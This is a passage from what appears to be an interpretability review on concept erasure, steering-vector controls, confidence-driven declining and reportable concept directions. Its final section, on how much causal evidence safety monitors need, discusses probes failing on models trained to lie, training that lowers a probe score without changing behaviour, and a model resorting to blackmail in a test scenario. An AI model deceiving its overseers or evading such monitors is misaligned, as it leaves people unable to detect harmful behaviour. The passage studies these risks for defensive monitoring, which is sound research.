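In the two-coordinate example from the section on truthfulness and sentiment, the discriminant is (1, −0.98) and the mean difference is (2, 0). LEACE replaces h₁ with 0.98h₂, its best linear estimate from the shared noise, and leaves h₂ unchanged. Both class averages become (0, 0), and the mean squared change is 1.2. Deleting h₁ would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 5.1.

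Projecting out the discriminant itself would leave class averages of about (0.49, 0.50) and (−0.49, −0.50), and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.64. This is why the older procedure needed many rounds. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment, 20 rounds of that procedure reduced the dimension of BERT's activations by 360, while LEACE reduced it by 17. Researchers sometimes erase a concept by subtracting each activation's component along a steering vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to LEACE if the activations are centred on zero, uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction.

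### What erasure can leave behind or take away

LEACE doesn't remove non-linear traces of the label. Suppose every negative example scores 0 on some coordinate, while half the positive examples score 1 and the other half −1. Both classes average 0, but squaring the coordinate recovers the label, and the model's later layers can compute non-linear functions such as squaring.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can even keep some ability to rank examples. If three quarters of the positive examples score 1, the rest score −3 and every negative example scores 0, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. The guarantee concerns a predictor's average loss, and in that average the scores of −3 cancel the gain from the scores of 1.

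LEACE also removes correlated properties to the extent that their averages differ between the labelled groups. If all the test-like prompts are multiple-choice questions, erasing "evaluation awareness" will also erase much of the information about format. If the model's behaviour then changes, we can't tell which of the two it was using, so erasure doesn't show whether the probe was named correctly.

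Later layers may also rebuild what researchers erase from one layer. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers separately, leaving the word visible to the model. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. The table gives the prediction loss of three models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL, an earlier method, makes the class averages equal without adjusting for correlations between coordinates.

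| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Prediction from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

This is good evidence that the models rely on part of speech, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Both erasure methods remove the same linear information, but SAL does much more damage. In Pythia 6.9B, even LEACE makes predictions worse than token frequency alone would, so it probably disrupts more than the model's knowledge of grammar. The random control is also weak. It removes fewer than 20 random directions out of several thousand, which contain under 1% of the variance on average, so it disturbs the model much less than removing directions along which real activations differ.

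### Controls for steering

A steering vector may change the model's answer because it carries the concept or because it disrupts the model's reading of the question, as strong emotion vectors did when Claude described fraud as heartwarming. Researchers usually compare the vector with random directions of the same length, but vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. Later layers may hardly respond to a random vector but respond strongly to one that resembles a difference between the model's activations on real texts.

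A fairer comparison would match random pushes to the concept vector by their side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did with their own directions. Several random directions are better than one, because the spread of their effects shows how large an effect arbitrary pushes can have. Vectors for unrelated concepts, built by the same method, are an even stricter control because they also correspond to real differences between texts.

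It also helps to test a push in the opposite direction, because general disruption would often change behaviour the same way in both cases, while pushes along a concept should have opposite effects. But even a well-controlled steering effect shows only that the model can respond to a change along the direction, as with h₃ in the earlier example.

### Why steering is unreliable

Steering can work on average but have no effect, or the wrong effect, on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's master's thesis, examines why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun used 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with the average difference between paired activations.

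Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions. The average alone can't show whether they do. Two pairs with differences (1, 0) and (1, 0) have the average (1, 0), and so do two pairs with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). The steering vector is the same in both cases, but it describes the pairs poorly in the second, where its cosine with each difference is only 0.32, compared with 1 in the first.

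The other predictor was how well the positive and negative examples separated along the steering vector. Steering can still work without good separation, because in Gemma the mean difference hardly separated true from false answers but still steered the model. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, but the prompt types worked about equally well overall and mostly on the same behaviours, so changing the prompts is unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly.

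According to Braun, a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly because the model represents them non-linearly. If so, a steering experiment may fail even when the model uses the concept.

### Confidence and declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) combined prediction with steering. They asked models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each and recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. They asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline. Because they measured confidence before the model could decline, the decision to decline can't have affected the measurement. In GPT-4o, the effect of confidence on declining was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor, including the difficulty of the question. The model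 was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations at the last prompt token for 25 confident and 25 less confident trials. The model had answered correctly in all 50, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. It was added to the model's activations on 500 other questions, at no more than 6% of the typical activation length.

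Without steering, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. General disruption is unlikely to cause such large and opposite effects from small pushes. But the main comparison was with no steering, so it doesn't show how much a random direction would change the rate.

The vector may also encode more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, the fifth option. The probability of declining averaged 0.12 in the confident trials and 0.27 in the others, so the vector could partly push Gemma directly toward or away from declining. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between declining and the real answers. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so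 a shift in these probabilities is very nearly the decision itself and can't show that confidence caused it.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a more specific test in Gemma 4 31B. The test steered the model with the part of a direction for verbally reported confidence that is at right angles to the direction for confidence in the output probabilities. Steering toward low confidence still made the model decline more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely declined.

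Kumaran and colleagues also fitted probes at the token where they had steered. The probes explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variance in the model's verbal ratings, but they separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any remaining information about correctness did not help predict whether the model would decline. A probe trained to predict whether an answer would be correct would therefore mostly have missed what governed the model's behaviour here.

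### The part of a concept that a model can report

A probe can also read two parts of a concept that the model uses differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separated such parts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in which a small push most raises that token's score as a present or later output, averaged over 1,000 texts. They then approximated each concept's vector with a positive combination of 16 of these directions. I will call this approximation the reportable part and the rest of the vector the remainder.

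The concept vectors were mean differences, taken just before Claude replied to a request such as "Tell me about" the concept. The reportable part accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance. The researchers then asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item along either the reportable part of the vectors or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials with the reportable part and 5% with the remainder.

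The remainder might have worked by causing later layers to rebuild the reportable part. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment while holding the relevant reportable coordinates at their original values. The effect of the remainder fell to zero.

The researchers selected the reportable directions for their effect on output, which partly explains this result. Questions with an unspoken step are a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" along the reportable directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also built mean-difference probes for unspoken steps without using the reportable directions, then split each probe into a reportable part and a remainder, as before. Across 90 questions, exchanging the reportable part changed the answer as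 predicted 61% of the time. Exchanging the remainder did so 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers held the reportable coordinates fixed.

When a probe reads both parts, most of its score can come from the part with the weaker effect on the model's report. Suppose a concept vector has length 1, and its reportable part has 7% of the squared length and is at right angles to the remainder. If the probe direction is the whole vector, an activation containing the whole vector scores 1, one containing only the remainder scores 0.93, and one containing only the reportable part scores 0.07. Losing the reportable part would therefore barely lower the score, even though that part matters most for the model's report. The probe could still predict well in ordinary text, where the two parts may rise and fall together. Scoring them separately would show when one changes without the other.

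Even the reportable part doesn't affect every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in several languages, including Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Claude then said that the Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The name of the language was readable about equally often in both kinds of task, so you couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model was using it.

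Claude broke lines at the right width even when the line length couldn't be read from the reportable directions. The length did appear there when a question required it. A low score on such a direction therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

### How much causal evidence a monitor needs

A monitor that flags conversations for review may not need causal evidence. Google's probes for cyberattack requests are useful if they separate attacks from harmless prompts, whether or not Gemini uses the same direction when it writes its reply. Requiring every probe to steer well would also exclude some of the best detectors, since the directions that detected truthfulness most accurately were poor at steering it. Steering is also unreliable, so a failed steering test would be a weak reason to discard a monitor that predicts well.

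Causal evidence is useful because a correlation between a probe's score and a behaviour can break when the model or its inputs change. For example, lie detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on models trained to lie. If harmful behaviour depends on the activation that a probe measures, a model can't easily keep the behaviour while the score stays low. If it doesn't, further training could lower the score without changing the behaviour. This risk is greatest if developers train the model to lower the score. Causal evidence reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model may be able to produce the same behaviour in another way, and a result for one task may not hold for another.

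If a probe is used for flagging, I think testing it on realistic conversations and retesting it after every round of training matter more than a steering experiment. A claim such as "the model resorted to blackmail because it was desperate" needs much more evidence, because it is a causal claim about the model's state. The steering experiments with Claude's "desperate" vector show that the direction can affect blackmail. But steering away from a concept can push activations below their usual level, so it is not the same as removing the concept. A stronger test would hold the "desperate" score at its ordinary level during the scenario, much as activation capping does on the Assistant Axis, and compare the result with the effects of equally disruptive limits on other directions.
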